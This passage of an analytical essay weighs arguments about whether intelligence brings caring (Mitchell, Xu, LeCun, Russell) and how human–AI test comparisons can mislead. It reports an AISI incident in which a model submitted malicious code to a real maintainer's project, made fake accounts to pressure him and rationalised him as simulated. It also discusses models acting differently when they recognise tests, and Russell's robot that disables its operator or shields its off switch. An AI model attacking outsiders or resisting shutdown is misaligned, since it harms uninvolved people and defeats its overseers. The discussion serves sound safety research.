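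The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that ability and caring would be linked in a machine. In the Science article, Mitchell recalls that scholars once expected chess, translation and conversation to require general human-level intelligence, and were wrong each time. She tells the story as a warning about trusting intuitions, but it also shows that machines have repeatedly gained one ability without others that accompany it in people. Jagged abilities are the latest example, and Mitchell herself says that skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks much better in people than in AI. If the links between human abilities don't carry over to machines, we have little reason to count on the link between ability and caring.

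Mitchell could answer that taking control of a society, unlike winning at chess, requires an understanding of people that no machine could gain without living among them. She would need to show only that the abilities required to take control depend on a human-like upbringing, not that every ability does. This is the best form of her objection, but it is a prediction about future machines, which studies of human brains can't settle.

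An LLM can be dangerous even if it has no desires of its own, because people can give it a task and training can make it persistent in completing one. Any harm it does in pursuing a goal is the same whether or not the goal was its own.

### Many goals instead of one

Bowen Xu (徐, 2024), a doctoral student at Temple University who works on AGI, translated Mitchell's Science article into Chinese and published a reply alongside it. He argues that defining intelligence as maximising reward misleads people into thinking that an AGI would pursue one goal. Researchers such as Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel have long held that an AGI should have many goals. On this view, its designers wouldn't fix the goals in advance. The system would learn what its goals mean from experience, some of them would conflict, and it would have limited resources for pursuing them, as people do. Xu concludes that the paperclip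 story doesn't apply to AGI, and that AGI wouldn't inevitably destroy humanity.

He agrees with Mitchell about the paperclip machine but not about the body. A system can have a general way of learning even if what it learns depends on its body and surroundings. He thinks of intelligence as what people, animals, groups and perhaps aliens have in common, and finding that requires ignoring biological details.

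Xu is right that a single fixed goal is a poor description of most minds, and conflicting goals may restrain one another. They don't always prevent harm, since people have many learned and conflicting goals and some people still start wars. In the factory example, more goals would mean more columns in the table, which would help people only if one of the columns were about them and had enough weight. A system that learns its goals from experience might also learn harmful ones, which its designers would find harder to predict than a goal they had written down themselves.

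Xu is also describing how an AGI *should* work, and companies may build something else. Bostrom claims only that harmful combinations of ability and goals are possible, not that disaster is inevitable. An AGI with many goals could still have such a combination.

### A model that attacked a real person's project

An incident in July 2026 led to an experiment on the difference between knowing and caring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some of their safety filters switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, which covered several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude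 Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

The model's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might not have known they were real, or might not have cared. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute didn't yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

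The institute's researchers then did roughly what one would do with the paperclip factory, which was to correct the model's information and see whether it acted differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the procedure:

1. They took the model's summary of its work so far, from just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents rely on such summaries to keep track of long tasks.
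2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access, and counted how often it continued the attack. They did this 25 times for each amount of added information.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

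With about four additions, the model's answers usually described the attack as harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

So information about who would be harmed didn't lower the attack rate, but a direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks. In the factory example, this looks more like a low w than a mistake in the last column, because someone who cared about the maintainer wouldn't have needed the prohibition.

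### What the test shows about Mitchell's objection

The test bears on the claim about motivation, that any system that understands what people want will act on it. The system could correctly answer that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models that the researchers compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would do harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

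A defender of the claim could say that the model didn't know about the harm *while it was attacking*. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack included explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

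Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this. If they are right, knowing and caring were less separate in this model than in the factory example. That fits Mitchell's view that the parts of a mind affect one another. But it does not support her argument that understanding would improve a machine's goals, because here the goal distorted the model's understanding.

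Mitchell could also deny that the model understood anything. Perhaps its answers about harm were only fluent text, and a system with real understanding wouldn't answer one way and act another. That would preserve the claim about motivation, but the model still planned an attack and tried to use social pressure on a stranger. If machines can do such things without understanding people, we can't rely on understanding to make dangerous machines safe.

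Mitchell told Riley that she objects to people calling AI systems "devious" or "scheming". The experiment does not depend on such words, because it compares a model's answers with its actions.

A single case can refute a claim about every system without showing how common the problem is. This case involved cybersecurity challenges, in which simulated targets are normal, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about how far their findings apply to other tasks. The follow-up used simulations, which models sometimes recognise. The researchers also relied on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not show what produced the behaviour.

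They also ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The results don't show that more capable models behave better. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's reasoning usually described the results it was getting as fabricated. Anthropic's models went from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then down to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The later Anthropic models were also much better at recognising the scenarios as tests, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or only more aware that they were being tested.

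The incident doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis either. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task that people had given it, which is very different from having paperclips as a final goal. And one bad combination of ability and behaviour doesn't show that almost any combination is possible.

It also isn't evidence against the claim about development, because Mythos 5 didn't develop by living among people. Researchers could test a version of that claim by training models in several ways, including some that give them long experience of living and working alongside people. They could then check whether the models that best predict what people want also act on it most reliably when they don't expect anyone to be watching.

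## Where LeCun and Mitchell differ from each other

LeCun and Mitchell both argued in a 2023 debate in Toronto that AI is not an existential threat, but for different reasons. LeCun thinks a machine's goals are separate from its intelligence, so engineers can choose safe ones. Mitchell doubts that the two can be separated. On this point LeCun is closer to Tegmark and Bengio, their opponents in the debate, than to Mitchell.

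### The debate question by question

The positions below come from The Hub's pre-debate interviews, Mitchell's articles, a summary by Byrnes, and Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the debate recording.

| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build human-level AI? | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, once they invent the missing parts | In principle |
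| Is it near? | Perhaps only a few years away | Unknown, perhaps 3 years or 30 | Perhaps 5 to 20 years away | No |
| Will LLMs lead to it? | They are a reason to expect it soon | Partly, but they lack deliberate reasoning | No | No, they lack experience of the world |
| Do goals come with intelligence? | No | No, but almost any goal makes survival useful | No, engineers set them | Perhaps, since nobody has shown that they come apart |
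| Can engineers make it safe? | Perhaps, with a pause and regulation | Perhaps, with research and regulation | Yes, as they did with jet engines | Present AI is a tool, and governments can regulate it |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. The machine-made summary often leaves out who was speaking, but it was probably Mitchell who conceded that human-level AI is possible in principle. The same speaker went on to describe human intelligence as adapted to human needs and problems, and Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* attributes that passage to her. The figure of 5 to 20 years for LeCun comes from Byrnes; LeCun gave The Hub no date. He has since sounded more doubtful about going beyond the human level. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term,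 he replied "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime.

LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed about misuse. LeCun relied on AI being powerful, telling The Hub that good people will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded than bad ones. Mitchell thought misuse was the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she relied on AI being fairly weak, doubting that it would give attackers a new and uniquely powerful weapon. She also expected society's many layers of institutions and technology to absorb a sudden shock.

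They differed in the same way about people gradually handing over their decisions to machines. LeCun expected the machines to remain under human command however capable they became. Mitchell didn't think AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life, at least in the near future.

These answers are compatible. The risk over a given period is roughly the chance that someone builds a machine capable of taking control, multiplied by the chance that such a machine would be unsafe. If each chance were 20 percent, the risk would be 4 percent. Mitchell argues that the first chance is small, and LeCun argues that the second is. But if Mitchell's view of goals is correct, some of LeCun's reasons for thinking the second chance is small no longer hold.

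### LeCun on the wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out those reasons in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense helps a system reach a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is.

Zador and LeCun explain the common fear of AI in evolutionary terms. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and have more offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence comes with a drive to dominate. But animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI hasn't been through. They conclude that in AI "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it".

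That is close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who warn about AI rely on. Yet in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt's table of the speakers' views lists LeCun as rejecting the thesis on the ground that intelligence is generally beneficial. The table is probably wrong. Von Wendt notes that nobody mentioned the thesis by name on stage, and LeCun can believe that intelligence usually does good while accepting that it could serve a bad purpose. The 2019 article even includes a scenario in which armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war, though under human command.

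LeCun used the same argument in 2023, when he told The Hub that people have drives for dominance and submission because they are a social species, like baboons and chimpanzees, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He said engineers would build machines without that desire and make them "subservient to us." The 2019 article qualifies the point about orangutans, noting that competing males occasionally fight over females. It also says that female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, and suggests that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

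The animals are decent evidence that intelligence and ambition don't always go together. But an orangutan with no interest in ruling other orangutans will still fight off a leopard, and a machine could likewise resist people without wanting power over them.

### Russell's coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied with an argument of this kind. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Even without hatred, emotions or a survival instinct, the robot will press the button if there is any chance of being switched off, because doing so makes it more likely to fetch the coffee.

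LeCun thought this would matter only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared raising the concern to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would build a car without brakes.

To see what a safeguard can do, suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, the person has a 1 percent chance of switching the robot off, and the safeguard is a 10-point penalty for harming anyone.

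| Robot's choice | Score without the safeguard | Score with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person | 1 | −9 |
| Block its own off switch | 1 | 1 |

Russell's model contains only the first two choices. With those, LeCun is right that a simple safeguard solves the problem, because any penalty above 0.01 points would be enough. The third choice comes from Zador, who pointed out that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone because it could put a forcefield around its off switch. He meant this to show that killing people is rarely the best plan. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. A penalty for harming people doesn't stop the robot from protecting its switch, so the designers would have to think of that case too.

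LeCun also replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. That is true, and it shows that Russell overstated his case in an earlier interview when he said that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. A machine whose goal was to shut down on request would be another exception. But many jobs people want AI to do, such as running a company, have no natural end.

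LeCun also proposed building a second machine whose only purpose would be to neutralise a rogue one. He thought it would win because specialised machines always beat general ones given similar computing power. Bengio, acting as a kind of mediator, understood Russell to mean that the defensive machine could also have badly chosen goals, and would be armed. Byrnes similarly objected that LeCun's argument about good people having better AI fails if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is reliably good.

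Russell then told LeCun that companies were already giving machines the wrong objectives, for instance by having social media systems maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun considered it unremarkable, since people had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

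Both were right about Facebook, where capable engineers chose a poor objective and were able to change it. But the system wasn't trying to stop them, so the case is weak evidence about how a machine with a reason to resist correction would behave. Bengio added that more powerful systems would do more damage before anyone could fix them and leave less time to react.

By the end, LeCun thought they might agree that people can't foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, that they must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives, and that they must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that nobody could modify. In his view, existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change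 as a threat. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting the goals right, while Russell was not.

Russell and LeCun both treated intelligence as a means to an end, so their disagreement did not depend on what the word means. They disagreed about whether people would notice and fix a badly chosen goal in time. The 2026 experiment with Claude Mythos 5 gives some support to both views, since adding an instruction not to attack stopped most of the attacks but not all.

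In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a reviewer later doubted that the thread had changed many minds. Bengio did change his mind, but for other reasons. In 2019 he thought that powerful AI was probably not near and that researchers could perhaps solve the problem of its goals. By 2023 he was arguing for the motion in Toronto, and he told The Hub that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him reconsider.

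### The machine LeCun wants to build

In Toronto, LeCun proposed a design called objective-driven AI. According to Video Highlight, a set of objectives and safety constraints would govern everything the machine did, and engineers could build in emotions such as empathy to make it easier to control. The world models he wants to build fit this design. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he described systems that plan their actions to fulfil an objective.

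LeCun thinks this would be safer than an LLM, which has no such built-in constraints. Russell's argument also applies to it, because it looks for whatever plan best fulfils its objective. Its safety therefore depends heavily on whether the objectives and constraints cover plans that the designers haven't thought of. LeCun told The Hub that nobody had built his solution, "so we don't know if it works", and a moment later that he had a solution and therefore wasn't worried. Byrnes thinks it would not work, and would produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people.

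LeCun expects engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed environment, and make them smarter only gradually. As a fallback, he said that engineers won't build such machines if they can't make them safe. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous. This is a sensible way to develop a technology, provided the tests reveal the danger and competitors stop too. A nuclear car is also easier to assess than a machine that may behave differently when it recognises a test, as some recent models might.

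### Do LeCun and Mitchell contradict each other?

Mitchell's doubt about separating goals from intelligence could mean at least three things, and each has different consequences for LeCun's obedient machine.

| What Mitchell might mean | Consequence for LeCun's machine |
|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that goals and intelligence can come apart. | It may be possible, but LeCun is too confident about it. |
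| Greater intelligence brings more regard for what people want. | It is possible, but it would be safe even without LeCun's constraints. |
| Human-like intelligence brings needs and motives of its own. | It is unlikely, because engineers couldn't simply choose its goals. |

Mitchell states the cautious version in *Science*. LeCun could be right about machines even if she is right about the evidence. But they still disagree about how much anyone knows, because Zador and LeCun stated as fact that intelligence and the survival instinct are "decoupled" in AI.

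LeCun also needs less than the full orthogonality thesis. His plan requires only that a machine can be both very capable and obedient. Tegmark and Bengio's argument requires that a machine can be both very capable and indifferent to people. Each side could in principle be right about its own combination and wrong about the other's.

In the debate Mitchell sounded closer to the second version. Video Highlight reports that she attacked the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", the idea that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still lack the common sense to see why they had asked for something. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, summarised her in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* as saying that the machines' "very intelligence will stop them from destroying the planet", though he expected that she might object to his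 wording. If this is her view, she and LeCun agree that a superintelligent machine would be safe but disagree about why. It would also mean that LeCun is wrong that intelligence can serve any goal, because a machine that cared about what people want could hardly serve in the robot armies he describes.

The third version is the most awkward for LeCun. According to Ynetnews, Mitchell said in Toronto that people have their own problems, needs and motivations and are deeply embedded in a physical, cultural and social environment. If a machine could gain human-level intelligence only by living in a similar way, it might also pick up some human motives, including the wish for status that LeCun wants to leave out. Mitchell used the point to argue that such machines are a long way off, and didn't draw this conclusion herself. But anyone who accepted that conclusion would have less reason to trust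 LeCun's safeguards, and might worry more about AI in the long run.

LeCun's plan to build emotions into machines brings him a little closer to Mitchell, since it gives emotions a part in controlling an intelligent machine. But he treats an emotion as one more thing an engineer can specify, while Mitchell thinks people's emotions are bound up with their bodies and social lives. Erez Firt raised a similar objection to LeCun in the Ynetnews analysis. He argued that a machine's emotions would come from a non-human body and a non-human "culture", so they probably wouldn't be human emotions, and people couldn't count on them to keep the machine under control.

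So on all three readings, LeCun and Mitchell disagree about whether anyone can be confident of choosing a machine's goals. On the third reading only, they also disagree about whether LeCun's obedient machine is likely to be possible.

### Training on language alone

They agree more closely about what is missing from LLMs. Mitchell told The Hub that people have bodies and from babyhood have "actively intervened on the world" to see how it works. She said much of what they learn this way is never written down, so a system "passively trained on language" can't have the same kind of knowledge. In a 2026 lecture, LeCun similarly called the belief that LLMs alone will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" and said that AI would need to learn from video, images, audio and scientific data as well as text (French Tech Journal, *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun*, 2026).

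Many leading models now also learn from images and sound, so an objection to training only on language no longer fully applies to them. Mitchell's point about acting on the world is harder to answer, because learning from a video of a falling cup is different from learning by knocking one over.

LeCun and Mitchell both describe human intelligence as specialised. LeCun infers from this that machines can overtake people at one task after another, while Mitchell concludes that machines trained on human data will miss much of what people understand about the world.

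Byrnes reports a much sharper disagreement, writing in his summary of the debate that Mitchell thinks LeCun's own research programme is "doomed to fail as well". Little evidence supports this. She doesn't mention the programme in her interview with The Hub, and Video Highlight's summary of the recording includes no remark from her about it, though a summary could have missed one. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, another viewer's account, her central view is that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously now.

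Byrnes probably inferred Mitchell's opinion of LeCun's work from her doubts about the whole field. But she could expect LeCun to make slow progress without thinking he will fail. Her stated objection to LLMs counts slightly in favour of his programme, which aims to build systems that learn from more than text and plan actions in the world.

LeCun and Mitchell respond differently to warnings about present systems. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the story and told The Hub that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web, and that a person had typed everything in and suggested using a hired worker. She concluded that present systems "don't want anything". LeCun accepts that an AI could behave badly and expects engineers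 to fix it, so his case doesn't depend on such details.

### Five ways the speakers talked past each other

Byrnes criticised all four speakers, including the two he agreed with, and described five confusions in the debate:

1. **Whether to count future safety work.** LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers *would* solve it. To an outsider, fires spreading through a city may seem a minor problem, because the fire service prevents them. The fire chief thinks about them constantly.
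2. **Dates and LLMs.** The speakers kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes pointed out that people would call a giant meteor due in 2123 an existential threat.
3. **Mood.** Both sides made real arguments in ways that also encouraged the audience to feel good or bad about AI in general.
4. **Policy.** The speakers slid from whether there is a risk to what governments should do about it. Someone can think alcoholism is a serious problem and still oppose Prohibition.
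5. **Priorities.** Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this takes for granted that the risk is tiny, which was the question under debate.

The confusion about safety work is partly verbal, but it comes from the word "threat" rather than "intelligence". Bengio came close to saying so on stage when he told LeCun that proposing solutions "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Without the word, the debaters could have asked how likely a catastrophe would be without any special effort, and then how likely with the effort they expected. LeCun could have answered "high" to the first question and "very low" to the second. Byrnes didn't think this confusion did much damage, and it didn't apply to Mitchell, who saw no such risk in the foreseeable future.

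The speakers argued about dates because the motion was badly specified, and they could have done so even if all four had shared one definition of intelligence. The confusion about mood came from trying to win over an audience, and the confusion about policy came from treating "this is dangerous" as if it meant "ban this". It is fair to debate priorities, but that debate can't establish how large a risk is.

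The motion also didn't say how large a risk had to be to count. Tegmark said his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible", and a risk of one in a million fits both descriptions. Their estimates were much further apart. In von Wendt's table, Tegmark puts the risk above 10 percent and LeCun compares it to that of an asteroid wiping people out. Von Wendt at first listed Bengio's estimate of 10 to 50 percent as the chance of an existential catastrophe, but Bengio wrote in to explain that it was the chance of superhuman AI. The estimate came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

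The meaning of "intelligence" did matter at one point in the debate, when Mitchell attacked the idea of a dumb superintelligence. She was talking about machines that surpass people in every respect, including common sense, while the danger that Tegmark and Bengio described requires only a machine that is much better than people at getting results. Byrnes treated this separately from the five confusions he listed, as a disagreement about whether a machine can know what people value without being motivated by it. Unlike those confusions, this disagreement would remain even if the speakers had agreed on a date, a policy and a threshold for risk.

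## Checking that people and AI are compared on the same terms

Much of the evidence in arguments about machine intelligence comes from giving people and AI the same test. The third step is to check that both took it on the same terms. A model may score below people because nobody explained the task to it, or above them because it had already seen the answers. Either mistake can mislead someone judging how close machines are to outdoing people at anything that matters.

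Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular test, from competence, which is what they can do under suitable conditions. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a student who performs well by cheating, without any competence, and another who knows the subject but fails because of nerves.

Studies of babies show how hard it can be to tell a lack of knowledge from a failure to show it. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think they do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

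Chaz Firestone's 2020 article *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applied the distinction to AI. It asks how researchers can tell whether a machine's strange mistakes reflect a deep difference from the human mind or only a superficial one. The same question arises about a machine's successes.

### Six things to check

Unequal terms can favour either side, as these examples show.

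| Check | Terms that favour people | Terms that favour AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same instructions and practice | People get training and feedback, but the model gets only the question. | Engineers spend weeks refining the prompt, but people see the task once. |
| 2. Same tools and time | People have pen and paper, but the model must answer at once. | The model can run code, but people work unaided. |
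| 3. Same input format | People see a picture, but the model gets a list of numbers. | The model gets tidy text, but people must make sense of a cluttered picture. |
| 4. Items that neither has seen | The model gets altered items, but people get the familiar ones. | The model's training data included the questions or close copies. |
| 5. A properly sampled human group | The researchers use the best expert's score. | The researchers use a few distracted volunteers. |
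| 6. Scoring that looks at how an answer was reached | The model finds the right rule but loses the mark for poor formatting. | The model gets the right answer by a shortcut that would fail elsewhere. |

Most of these checks are standard practice in psychology. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes the first five in its proposed test procedure and adds that an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The sixth is more controversial.

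### Practice before the test

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. In "The keys that the man near the cars holds are rusty", for instance, "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the other nouns in between. People did better than the models on the difficult cases, which looked like evidence that the models lacked a basic part of human grammar.

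A year later Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Millière and Rathkopf recount that he added a few examples to the models' prompts to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test.

The second comparison is still the fairer one, even if the examples taught the models something instead of just revealing what they could already do. The training could have taught people something too. Models had caught up on this task by 2023, so the original gap isn't evidence of a weakness in current AI.

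The way a question is asked can also hide an ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether language models were sensitive to grammar. They asked a model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they checked directly which sentence the model treated as more probable. The second method often gave better results. Answering the question in words also requires a model to talk *about* grammar, which is a separate skill from using it. Researchers call this kind of extra requirement an auxiliary task demand.

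### Letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet

It can be hard to say which demands are extra. One dispute over this concerned letter puzzles that Mitchell and her former mentor Douglas Hofstadter introduced to study analogy. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? The usual answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Overall, GPT-3's odds of solving a puzzle were 1.76 times the students' odds, so if the students had solved half of the puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved about 64 percent. It also beat the average of 40 students on number puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test, although the best student got them all right.

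Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the puzzles' similarity to ones in its training data. They tested this by changing an arbitrary convention while leaving the reasoning the same, a method that *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had applied to several other kinds of task. A model's score should drop if it depends on the familiar version, but not if it has a general way of solving the problem.

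Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet by scrambling the order of the letters in some puzzles and replacing letters with symbols such as % and & in others. Each puzzle stated the new alphabet. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), their first study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the models did substantially worse.

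Their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar pattern in most of its other tests. For example, when the task was to choose which of two stories was the better analogy, the order of the options affected the models' answers but not people's. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lacked the robustness of human analogy-making, but they used only simple prompts and left other ways of prompting to later work.

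### Was it reasoning or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. One of their puzzles uses an alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t* and later contains *j r q a h v g m*. The solver is told that *q a h v* changes to *q a h m* and has to change *k w b f* in the same way. The answer is *k w b t*, because *m* is two places after *v* in this alphabet and *t* is two places after *f*. To find it, the solver has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly.

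Webb and his colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions of the letters, without anyone telling it to.

| | Puzzles with steps of one place | Puzzles with steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99 people, 6 puzzles each | 97 different people, 6 puzzles each |
| GPT-4 without code | 300 puzzles | 300 puzzles |
| GPT-4 with code | 60 puzzles | 60 puzzles |

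GPT-4 did clearly worse than people when it worked without code, but there was no detectable difference between them when it used code. It made 50 errors on the 120 puzzles, getting 67 percent right for steps of one and 50 percent for steps of two.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the right relation when it had help with the list. But the two GPT-4 tests also differed in another way: GPT-4 could write out its reasoning first in the test with code, but was instructed to give only the answer in the test without it. Writing out reasoning often improves a model's results even without code, so part of the gain may have come from that. A third test that allowed written reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

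The comparison is also open to objection under the second check, because GPT-4 had a tool that people lacked. Millière and Rathkopf argue that people also have to track how many steps to take, but may not find this a problem because they can look at the alphabet again. On that view, code compensates for a difficulty that people don't have. Someone who wants to know what the model can do unaided would still prefer the version without code.

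So the two sides were partly answering different questions. If "analogical reasoning" means spotting a relation and applying it elsewhere, counting is an extra demand and Webb's group has the better case. If it means solving new analogy problems reliably, as people do, then it includes keeping track of a list, and Lewis and Mitchell were right that the models they tested often failed. Leading models now routinely reason in writing and run code, so a score from a model that had to answer at once is weak evidence of how they perform in ordinary use.

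The dispute also shows how scoring can hide good reasoning. Suppose *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w* in the same alphabet, and the task is to change *h r q a j* in the same way. The intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, which gives *j r q a h*. But someone could just as reasonably notice that the second and fourth letters have swapped places, and answer *h a q r j*. The researchers marked that answer wrong. Such alternative rules accounted for 46 percent of GPT-4's errors when it used code, and 39 percent of people's errors, in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

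### Checking the rule as well as the answer

A solver can also reach the right answer using the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study by Mitchell's group, looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a simpler relative of Chollet's first ARC test. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The 480 tasks cover 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below.

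The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The human results came from online participants in an earlier study, who had seen the grids as pictures. Models usually receive ARC grids as rows of numbers (1 for blue, 2 for red and so on), so the researchers tested them with both pictures and numbers.

| Percentage of grids correct | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with code |
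|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

o3 was better than people at these tasks in one format and far worse in another. The rules for laying out an answer also affected scores. When the researchers accepted grids in which Claude had used the wrong brackets or separators, its score on numbers rose from 60.2 to 72.5 percent, almost the same as people's.

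They also asked each model to state the rule it had used, and sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or were wrong. In one task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, put their code numbers in order and choose the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which numbers happened to stand for which colours.

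When the models had the number format and access to code, about 27 percent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that judging by accuracy alone can greatly overestimate how well a model grasps the ideas being tested.

When the tasks were shown as pictures, accuracy underestimated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40 percent of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29 percent. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. The models often found the right rule but got the size of the grid wrong or put something in the wrong place.

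### Problems with the comparison of rules

The gap between 27 and 7 percent is large, but the comparison fails the third check. People saw colours and the models saw numbers, so people could not use a shortcut based on code numbers. The researchers acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from numbers, and that nobody has tested this. They say they aimed to challenge the inference from a high score to humanlike reasoning. The study shows that this inference is unsafe, but it is weaker evidence about how differently people and models would think given the same information.

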